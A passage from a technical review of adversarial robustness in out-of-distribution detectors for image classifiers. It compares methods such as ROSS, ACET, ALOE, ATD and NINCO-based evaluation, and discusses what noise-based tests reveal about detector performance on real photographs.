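Training against a bound requires a new network, while many recent detectors have to work with one that already exists. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, propose a detector of this kind called ROSS. It makes 25 copies of the image, adds different Gaussian noise to each, and computes an existing detector score for every copy. From these 25 scores it takes the median $m$ and the median absolute deviation $v$, a measure of how much they vary. The final score is

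$$s_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(t, m) + \max(0,\, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{0.05}{v}\right),$$

where $t$ is the value that 95% of in-distribution images exceed. An image whose median is above $t$ gets a bonus, which is larger if its score is stable under noise.

In tests on CIFAR-10, an attack changed each pixel of an OOD image by up to 8/255, or about 0.03, to make the image look in-distribution. The AUC of plain confidence fell to 3.8%. The AUC of ROSS based on plain confidence fell to 52.7%, which is far better but close to chance. The amount of added noise determines how much the detector's performance on clean images drops. The table shows AUCs for ROSS based on GEN, a score computed from the entropy of the class probabilities.

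| Standard deviation of the added noise | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 50.5 |

The bottom row looks stable under attack mainly because the detector can hardly distinguish the images to begin with. The main experiments use 0.1.

These attacks raised the underlying score, such as plain confidence, rather than the ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker the clearest gradient. To check this, they attacked ROSS directly, averaging gradients over several draws of the noise. With a limit of 4/255 and five noisy copies, the direct attack was weaker, leaving the AUC about 3 points higher. They also tried attacks without gradients, but these could not reliably lower ROSS's performance within the usual limits.

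The direct attack's weaker results are limited evidence that the detector is robust. The highest ROSS score in the region is at least as high as that of any image the other attack found there, so a direct attack that does worse on average has missed higher-scoring images already known to exist. A better direct attack would start from those images and search for higher scores.

An attacker could also raise the ROSS score by lowering the spread $v$, which the main attacks ignore. If $t$ is 0.60 and an attacked image has a median score of 0.99, the ROSS score is 2.94 when $v$ is 0.01 and 20.49 when $v$ is 0.001. The score is therefore very high where the network is confident and nearly flat, but an attack on the underlying score doesn't search for such areas. Real images can get the same increase, so it isn't clear how much this would help the attacker. ROSS has no certificate that bounds the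 effect of an attack, and its measured AUCs remain upper limits on its worst-case AUC.

### What the attacker is assumed to know

An attacker may know only the detector's outputs, may know the classifier but not the detector, or may know both completely. An attack designed with full knowledge of the detector is called adaptive. Whether a detector counts as robust depends on how much the tester assumes the attacker knows. Stoica and colleagues cite *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), by Lorenz and colleagues, among the studies that found many existing detectors vulnerable to attack.

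The noise test uses an attacker only to find the highest score in a region, so limiting the attacker's knowledge makes the upper limit on the AUC less informative. Limited knowledge can be a realistic assumption when the attacker represents a criminal or a prankster.

*TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) distinguishes between the two kinds of attack. Its detector combines three signals from an existing classifier: an energy score computed after subtracting each class's average logit, an estimate of how small a change in the late features would remove the top class's lead, and a measure of how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or cropped. The detector gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for the image.

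In the non-adaptive test, ten attacks alter ImageNet photographs until the classifier errs, without using any information about TriScore. The detector must distinguish the altered photographs from unaltered ones. TriScore's average AUC was between 62.1% and 72.0% on four networks. It was the best of 16 detectors on each network, but never by more than 1.7 points. A threshold that caught 95% of the altered photographs would also have flagged between 71% and 89% of the unaltered ones.

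These results are narrower in scope than those of the noise test, because the attacks weren't designed to evade TriScore. TriScore wasn't robust when Gursoy and Mansard attacked it directly, and they limit their claim to the non-adaptive setting. The images from the direct attacks often evaded other detectors that the attack hadn't targeted, including plain confidence and energy. Transferred images are a useful check because attacks can carry over between detectors in this way.

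They suggest defending TriScore by adding randomness to the way it combines its signals, or by making that step non-differentiable, so that it would "not expose a clean gradient path". Either change could lower an attack's success rate without removing any high-scoring images from the region. A test of such a detector would have to include transferred images and gradient-free search, because the design itself would make gradient attacks fail.

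## Judging what noise results say about other unfamiliar inputs

Deployed classifiers rarely receive noise images. Users are more likely to send a photograph of something the classifier has no class for, so the practical value of a noise result depends on how well it predicts the detector's performance on such photographs. Meinke and Hein tested all ten of their detectors on both, and the noise results did not predict the photograph results well.

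### Unfamiliar photographs

The table gives AUCs in per cent for six detectors trained on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet column uses 10,000 photographs from classes that don't overlap with CIFAR's, and the LSUN column uses pictures of classrooms.

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 87.3 | 87.5 | 91.9 | 95.8 |
| ODIN | 87.5 | 88.1 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.8 | 84.1 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
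| Outlier exposure | 95.3 | 94.7 | 98.6 | 98.8 |
| ACET | 86.9 | 86.5 | 91.2 | 93.7 |
| CCU | 94.2 | 93.3 | 98.2 | 98.2 |

ACET withstood every noise attack on this dataset, but its AUC is slightly lower than that of plain confidence in all four columns. Outlier exposure has the highest AUC in all four, even though it failed against every noise attack. An operator who chose between these two by their results on adversarial noise would pick ACET, which is 5 to 8 points worse on photographs.

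Results on plain noise are no better a guide to how a detector will do on other unfamiliar inputs. Mahalanobis scoring had a perfect AUC on uniform noise for CIFAR-10, but it has the lowest AUC in every column here.

CCU does well on both photographs and noise, probably for separate reasons. Its training on tiny images resembles outlier exposure and prepares it for photographs, while its density models keep its confidence low around noise. The density models don't seem to help with photographs, since CCU trails outlier exposure by 0.4 to 1.4 points in this table.

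Meinke and Hein call the results of ACET and two other methods "mixed" but say that the methods "clearly outperform the baseline", which is true of ACET only in some tests. With MNIST as the training data and handwritten letters as the unfamiliar data, ACET's AUC is 95.0%, compared with 89.2% for plain confidence. But ACET scores lower than plain confidence in all eight photograph tests of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

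Good results on one kind of noise don't guarantee good results even on another kind of noise. The ACET network for CIFAR-100 did well on uniform and adversarial noise, but its AUC on smoothed noise with no attack was 62.9%, about ten points below the AUC for plain confidence.

Surprisingly, ACET gains little from the tiny images, although outlier exposure trained on the same collection and gained eight points on CIFAR-100. ACET2, which trained with only uniform noise as outliers, had an AUC of 85.3% there, just 1.6 points below the main version. The search around each tiny image seems to cancel most of the benefit of training on it. One possible reason, which Hein and colleagues mention, is that if the outliers overlap with the in-distribution, the search can end on an image that really belongs to a class, and training then lowers the confidence on it. They considered this practically impossible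 for noise, but it is more plausible for the tiny images, many of which show animals and vehicles.

Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and ACET's weakness on photographs may depend on how it was trained. In the later study by Bitterwolf and colleagues, an ACET network for CIFAR-10 had an AUC of 90.7% on unaltered CIFAR-100 images, compared with 84.3% for a network with ordinary training.

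### What training on noise does for photographs

Hein and colleagues trained the original ACET networks to have low confidence around smoothed noise, without using any unfamiliar photographs. These networks therefore show more directly whether low confidence on noise carries over to such photographs. The table gives the share of unfamiliar photographs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

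| Trained on / tested against | Ordinary training | Noise training | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 78.3 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 71.1 |
| CIFAR-10 / LSUN | 66.7 | 68.0 | 67.7 |
| SVHN / CIFAR-10 | 34.8 | 20.9 | 14.0 |
| SVHN / LSUN | 32.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |

Noise training helps a lot for some pairs of datasets. A CIFAR-10 network trained to give low confidence on smoothed noise accepted only about a seventh as many house numbers as it did without that training. House numbers often consist of a few soft patches of colour, so they may resemble smoothed noise more than a photograph of a horse does. On CIFAR-100, however, noise training made practically no difference, with or without the search. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to lower on images whose structure resembles the training data.

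The baseline, plain confidence, also performed differently in the two studies. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on house numbers, its AUC was 85.0% in the earlier study and 95.8% in the later one. Both studies used ResNets, but the later network was more accurate, with an error of 5.6% instead of 8.9%. The difference of almost eleven points between the two networks is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table of photograph results, so a small lead on one trained network isn't strong evidence for a method.

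### Overconfidence beyond the tested region

A low score throughout the region around a noise image does not limit the score outside that region. The scaling test by Hein and colleagues shows that scores there can be high. The table gives the full results, with the median factor at which scaled noise reached 99.9% confidence and the share of images that were overconfident (above 95%) after clipping.

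| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median factor, ordinary training | 1.5 | 28.1 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| Median factor, ACET | $3.0\times10^{15}$ | 49.8 | 45.3 | 9.9 |
| Overconfident, ordinary training | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Overconfident, ACET | 0.0% | 50.2% | 3.4% | 0.0% |

Every ACET network reached 99.9% confidence once its inputs were scaled up far enough, as expected from the theorem about ReLU networks. On MNIST, this took pixel values in the quadrillions, far outside the range of real images. On CIFAR-100, the median scaling factor was the same for ACET as for ordinary training, although the caption says it is smaller for ordinary networks.

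SVHN is the important case because the problem there also affects valid images. At a factor of 49.8, about 98% of the pixel values exceed full brightness, so clipping leaves an almost white picture. The ACET network classified more than half of these pictures as a particular digit with over 95% confidence. The same network had rejected all adversarial noise in the box attack at the usual threshold, but the box is too small to contain these images.

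A camera can also produce a nearly white image by accident, through overexposure. An operator who relied on the noise attack alone would have missed this failure.

The two rows of overconfidence figures come from different pictures because each network has its own scaling factors. The factors for ACET on SVHN are larger, so its pictures are whiter. A direct comparison would run both networks on the same clipped images.

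### Small changes to unfamiliar photographs

Results on noise are weak evidence of how a detector handles photographs, so a tester can make adversarial changes to unfamiliar photographs instead. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel by at most 1/255, a single brightness level in an ordinary digital image. A person can't see this change, so the photograph remains just as unfamiliar.

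The attack takes ten steps, changing each OOD photograph to concentrate the class probabilities on one class and each in-distribution photograph to make those probabilities as even as possible. The noise test leaves the in-distribution images unchanged, which makes the attacker's task harder.

They also proposed a defence called ALOE, short for "adversarial learning with inlier and outlier exposure". It combines ordinary adversarial training with an attacked form of outlier exposure:

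$$\sum_{(x,y)}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} -\log p_y(x+\delta) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{z}\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} -\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^M \log p_k(z+\delta).$$

The first sum trains the network to classify inputs near its labelled images $x$ correctly, and the second trains it to give low-confidence predictions near unrelated images $z$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over six sets of unfamiliar photographs. "Accepted" is the FPR at 95% TPR.

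| Method | Accepted, no attack | Accepted, attack | AUC, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 51.67 | 99.98 | 10.34 |
| Outlier exposure | 4.47 | 99.99 | 25.13 |
| Outlier exposure with ODIN | 4.17 | 99.02 | 34.29 |
| Adversarial training | 66.99 | 98.44 | 66.73 |
| Adversarial training with outlier exposure | 10.46 | 88.91 | 78.39 |
| ALOE | 5.47 | 53.99 | 91.26 |
| ALOE with ODIN | 4.48 | 41.59 | 92.69 |

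Changing each pixel by one brightness level made the best existing detector accept 99% of unfamiliar photographs instead of 4%. Noise attacks allow much larger changes, but they start from images that most detectors score very low, while a photograph already has edges, textures and objects like those in the training data.

The rows also show the effect of each part of ALOE. Protecting only the labelled images gives an AUC of 66.7%. Adding unaltered outliers raises it to 78.4%, and attacking those outliers during training raises it to 91.3%. The paper's text gives 92.69% as ALOE's AUC, but that figure is for ALOE combined with ODIN. The comparison is still fair because the baseline, outlier exposure, is also combined with ODIN. Without ODIN on either side, the improvement would be 66 points rather than the reported 58.

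ALOE still accepted 54% of the attacked photographs, so it isn't a dependable filter here despite its AUC above 90%. With a limit of 4/255, the AUC of ALOE with ODIN fell to 78.8%, and the detector accepted 78.5% of the attacked photographs.

### When robustness carries over

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how far success with one set of outliers carries over to another. Let $U$ be the outliers used in training and $Q$ those in the test. For a detector $G$, let $m_U(G)$ and $m_Q(G)$ be the shares of each set that an attack can get accepted, and let $R_U(G)$ and $R_Q(G)$ be the averages of these shares with the share of in-distribution images that an attack can get rejected. Then

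$$R_Q(G) \;\le\; \inf_{G'} R_Q(G') \;+\; R_U(G) \;+\; \tfrac12\, d(Q,U),$$

where $G'$ ranges over all the detectors under consideration, and

$$d(Q,U) = \sup_{G,\,G'}\Big(\big[m_Q(G)-m_Q(G')\big]-\big[m_U(G)-m_U(G')\big]\Big).$$

The last quantity, $d$, measures how much the difference between two detectors can change from $U$ to $Q$. If every pair of detectors differs by about the same amount on both sets, $d$ is small, and a good result on the training outliers means a good result on the test outliers. But suppose two detectors each accept 1% of attacked noise, while one accepts 60% of attacked photographs and the other 10%. Then $d$ is at least 0.5, and the last term alone adds at least 25 percentage points to the bound.

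When $d$ is large, the theorem no longer guarantees that robustness carries over, though it still may. For noise and photographs, $d$ is probably large, because outlier exposure and ACET swap ranks between the two tests. The swap only suggests this, since the photographs in that comparison weren't under attack and the AUC isn't the error in the theorem, but a large $d$ is consistent with both sets of results.

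### Larger changes and attacks on either side

*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* raised the limit to 8/255 and attacked the in-distribution images, the OOD images or both. It averaged results over eight datasets, including scenes, birds, flowers and household objects. The table gives AUCs in per cent for five of the detectors trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | No attack | Only OOD attacked | Both attacked |
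|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer, plain confidence | 97.5 | 17.2 | 0.2 |
| ALOE, plain confidence | 84.3 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

HAT is a form of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy, and OpenMax recalibrates the logits with a statistical model of each class. ATD, the paper's own method, trains a separate network to distinguish in-distribution features from OOD ones. This network receives features extracted by a HAT network, along with extra OOD features produced by a generator. During training, ATD attacks the real images, both in-distribution and OOD, but not the generated features.

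The paper's claim that almost all earlier methods do worse than chance refers to attacks that change both in-distribution and OOD images. Under these attacks, all 26 earlier combinations of network and score have AUCs below 50% on CIFAR-10. When the attack changes only the OOD images, as in the noise test, 12 of the 26 stay above 50%, though none exceeds 65%.

The relevant column depends on the threat. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter controls only the unfamiliar image, while a saboteur who wants a car to reject real traffic signs must alter in-distribution images. A detector may resist one attack better than the other. For example, ATOM had an AUC of 44.7% when the attack changed the OOD images and 15.6% when it changed the in-distribution images.

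ATD faced 100 attack steps and the earlier methods only ten, so the comparison doesn't favour ATD in this respect. Adversarial images made to fool seven other detectors also did little harm to ATD, whose AUC stayed at 91.4% or higher when only the OOD images were altered. However, these attacks used a single gradient step, and attacking ATD directly remained much more effective. Methods that leave the classifier unchanged, such as the ROSS detector of 2026, have not matched ATD since.

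Researchers also disagree about whether a familiar photograph counts as OOD once someone has altered it to make the classifier err. Hein and colleagues say it does, since an altered image usually lies off the set of natural images. ACET, although trained only around noise, raised the AUC for detecting such images from 0.4% to 77.8% on SVHN and from 3.4% to 51.2% on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues count them as in-distribution, because an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Their detectors flagged at most 13% of these images on CIFAR-10, which they regard as correct. Flagging an altered photograph is therefore a success in one study and an error in the other, a conflict that uniform noise avoids.

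### Searching among plausible outliers

All these attacks add a pattern that no camera or everyday accident is likely to produce. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) object that such patterns are unnatural or unrelated to the content of the image, and so are only a limited test of robustness. A detector that resists tiny pixel changes to a photograph of a cat may still accept a photograph of another cat with an unusual combination of eye and fur colour.

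Yoon and colleagues replace the box around an image with the set of images that a generator $g$ can produce from a short list of numbers $z$. One generator uses five numbers to rotate, shift, scale and shear a given photograph. Another uses four to adjust brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. The third is StyleGAN2, a neural network that learns to produce new images similar to its training set. They trained it on the unfamiliar images themselves, either house numbers or faces, and it takes 64 numbers as input.

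The search needs only the detector's score, not its gradient. It samples the numbers $z$ from the distribution

$$p(z) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s(g(z))}{T}\right),$$

which favours images that look in-distribution to the detector. At every step, the search proposes a small random change to $z$. It accepts any change that raises the score and accepts a change that lowers it with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $\Delta$ is the drop. Yoon and colleagues measure scores in standard deviations and set $T = 1$, so the search accepts a drop of one standard deviation 37% of the time. This lets it leave a local peak. At the end it keeps the highest-scoring image it has visited.

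The main runs used 5,000 searches of 2,000 steps each, or ten million images per detector. At the reported scoring speeds, that takes about half an hour for a single classifier such as ACET and about three days for CSI, a detector that compares several transformed copies of each image.

The table gives AUCs in per cent for detectors trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The pixel attack changes each pixel by at most 0.01.

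| Detector | Unaltered | Pixel attack | Geometry | Colour | StyleGAN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.7 | 56.6 | 75.1 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| ACET | 96.6 | 90.5 | 75.3 | 86.8 | 42.5 |
| GOOD | 94.3 | 71.4 | 56.5 | 66.4 | 51.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 58.1 | 74.7 | 48.4 | 16.9 |
| ATOM | 99.6 | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.4 | 61.6 |
| CSI | 99.8 | 63.0 | 94.0 | 99.2 | 89.3 |

ACET is much more robust than outlier exposure to changes in individual pixels, the kind of change it was trained against. It has no advantage when the search rotates and shifts the image, and it is less robust than outlier exposure when the search changes colours or generates new house numbers. GOOD, which has proved bounds for boxes, does poorly under geometric changes. A rotation by a few degrees changes many pixels by far more than 0.01, so the rotated image is outside the box that the proof covers.

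By contrast, CSI is weak against the pixel attack but handles changes of geometry and colour well, probably because its training uses similar transformations. Its advantage also depends on what the images show. On generated faces, CSI's AUC fell to 48.4%, below ACET's 63.1% and outlier exposure's 73.6%.

Yoon and colleagues also looked for the highest-scoring generated image in a run of 1,000 searches. For outlier exposure, fewer than 1,800 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images scored higher than that generated house number, and for ACET, about 1,300 did. Both images would count as successes under the median rule of the noise test. For ACET, one unaltered house number scored above about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 images even before the search.

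The images that fool a detector are sometimes easy to describe. Mahalanobis scoring accepted pictures with a pink or cyan tint, and ACET accepted generated faces with a particular expression. Findings like these are more useful to an engineer than a patch of high-scoring static. For example, the engineer can add tinted images to the training outliers.

But a search through a generator still looks for the worst case. The numbers in the last column describe the highest-scoring image among thousands of attempts, so an AUC of 42.5% doesn't mean that ACET would confuse that share of the house numbers in a city. A StyleGAN2 trained on house numbers also can't produce a mug, so the search tests variation within one kind of outlier better than it tests how a detector handles kinds nobody has thought of. The pixel attack in this comparison used no gradients either, so the robustness in that column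 may be overstated.

### Simple images as a minimum requirement

People don't photograph static, so a noise result shouldn't be treated as an estimate of everyday performance. Failures on noise still matter, however. An operator wouldn't trust a smoke alarm that stays silent in a smoke-filled test chamber, even though few homes resemble one.

Each synthetic unit test in *In or Out?* is meant to expose a particular weakness that could matter in use, for instance when a camera fails. Many detectors struggled with these supposedly easy images, especially methods that did well on natural photographs. The white pictures from the scaling test would fit well among these tests, since an ACET network that is confident on half of them would be far above the 10% limit.

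Tests on photographs also have a weakness, because the supposedly unfamiliar photographs may contain familiar objects. *In or Out?* checked 400 random images from each of several datasets that researchers use as OOD data for ImageNet classifiers. Objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species, 41.6% from SSB-Hard and 25.6% from Textures. Only two datasets were below 5%. Some overlaps follow from the labels, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet, while others are accidental, such as a zebra among images of striped textures.

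Such images can make a better detector look worse. In one example, a vision transformer assigns high confidence to a picture of an empty desert road because it recognises the pole beside the road, and ImageNet has a class for poles. A weaker ResNet misses the pole and assigns low confidence. The test counts the transformer's answer as an error and the ResNet's as correct.

The effect on the AUC can be large. Suppose a perfect detector ranks every truly unfamiliar image below every familiar one, and the contaminated images score like ordinary familiar ones. With 59.5% contamination, its AUC would be

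$$0.405 \times 100\% + 0.595 \times 50\% \approx 70\%.$$

Contamination can also shrink the differences between detectors. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered the FPR at 95% TPR by 25.6 points for plain confidence and by 33.2 points for Mahalanobis scoring.

NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is the replacement dataset from the same study. Its creators individually inspected all 5,879 images, which span 64 classes. They conclude that a clean and difficult test set requires this manual work, because an automatic filter would have to solve the same problem as the detectors being tested. Noise requires no inspection, and a tester can generate a million images in seconds. It is the cleaner test, but it covers much less of the range of inputs a detector will receive.

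### How much depends on the classifier

Even a detector's results on photographs may not carry over to another trained classifier. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on each of 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in how they were trained. The differences were in data augmentation, adversarial training, self-supervised training and the length and details of the training schedule. All 21 detectors work on an existing classifier, so the study includes plain confidence, ODIN and Mahalanobis scoring but not ACET or outlier exposure.

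The eight test sets fall into four groups: "near" (NINCO and SSB-Hard), "far" (plants, textures and general photographs), "extreme" (MNIST digits and FashionMNIST clothing) and "synthetic" (the unit tests from *In or Out?*).

Krumpl and colleagues found that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, as many researchers expect, but only up to 76.2% accuracy, that of the original ResNet-50. Below that level, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUC was 0.38, mostly because adversarially trained networks are less accurate and worse at detection. Above it, the correlation was −0.08. With thousands of combinations of classifier, detector and test set, a correlation this small can be statistically significant, but it is too weak to show that higher accuracy does much harm. It is safer to conclude that further gains in accuracy stop helping.

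Individual detectors also differed from the average. On models more accurate than the baseline, SCALE and ReAct, which both modify the network's activations, lost a lot of performance, while GEN and GRAM lost hardly any. Krumpl and colleagues trace the losses to strong regularisation, such as training on blends of two images, which compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logits. This leaves less signal for detectors that rely on the size of logits or activations. A developer who downloads a newer, more accurate ResNet-50 may therefore need to choose a new detector.

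The rise and levelling off appeared in all four groups, but the gap between the best and worst results was smallest for near images and larger for extreme and synthetic ones. Digits on a black background are obviously unlike ImageNet images, yet results on them vary more with the choice of classifier and detector than results on difficult photographs do. Part of this difference may come from SSB-Hard, whose contamination limits how well any detector can do. Still, a tester who wants to know how a detector handles simple images has to test it on the classifier that will be used.

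A good AUC also leaves open what the detector has measured. It may give low scores to anything the classifier finds difficult, whether or not the input is unfamiliar. Krumpl and colleagues therefore also calculate the AUC separately for the in-distribution images the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. If $a$ is the classifier's accuracy on these images, the overall AUC is the weighted average

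$$\text{AUC} = a\,\text{AUC}_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{wrong}}.$$

If the classifier is 76% accurate, a detector with an overall AUC of 80% could have an AUC of 90% on the images the classifier gets right and 48% on those it gets wrong. The detector would then be no better than chance at telling a misclassified bird from a mug. Its score would reflect how hard an image is to classify more than how unfamiliar it is. The tester can do the same calculation for noise, using scores they already have.
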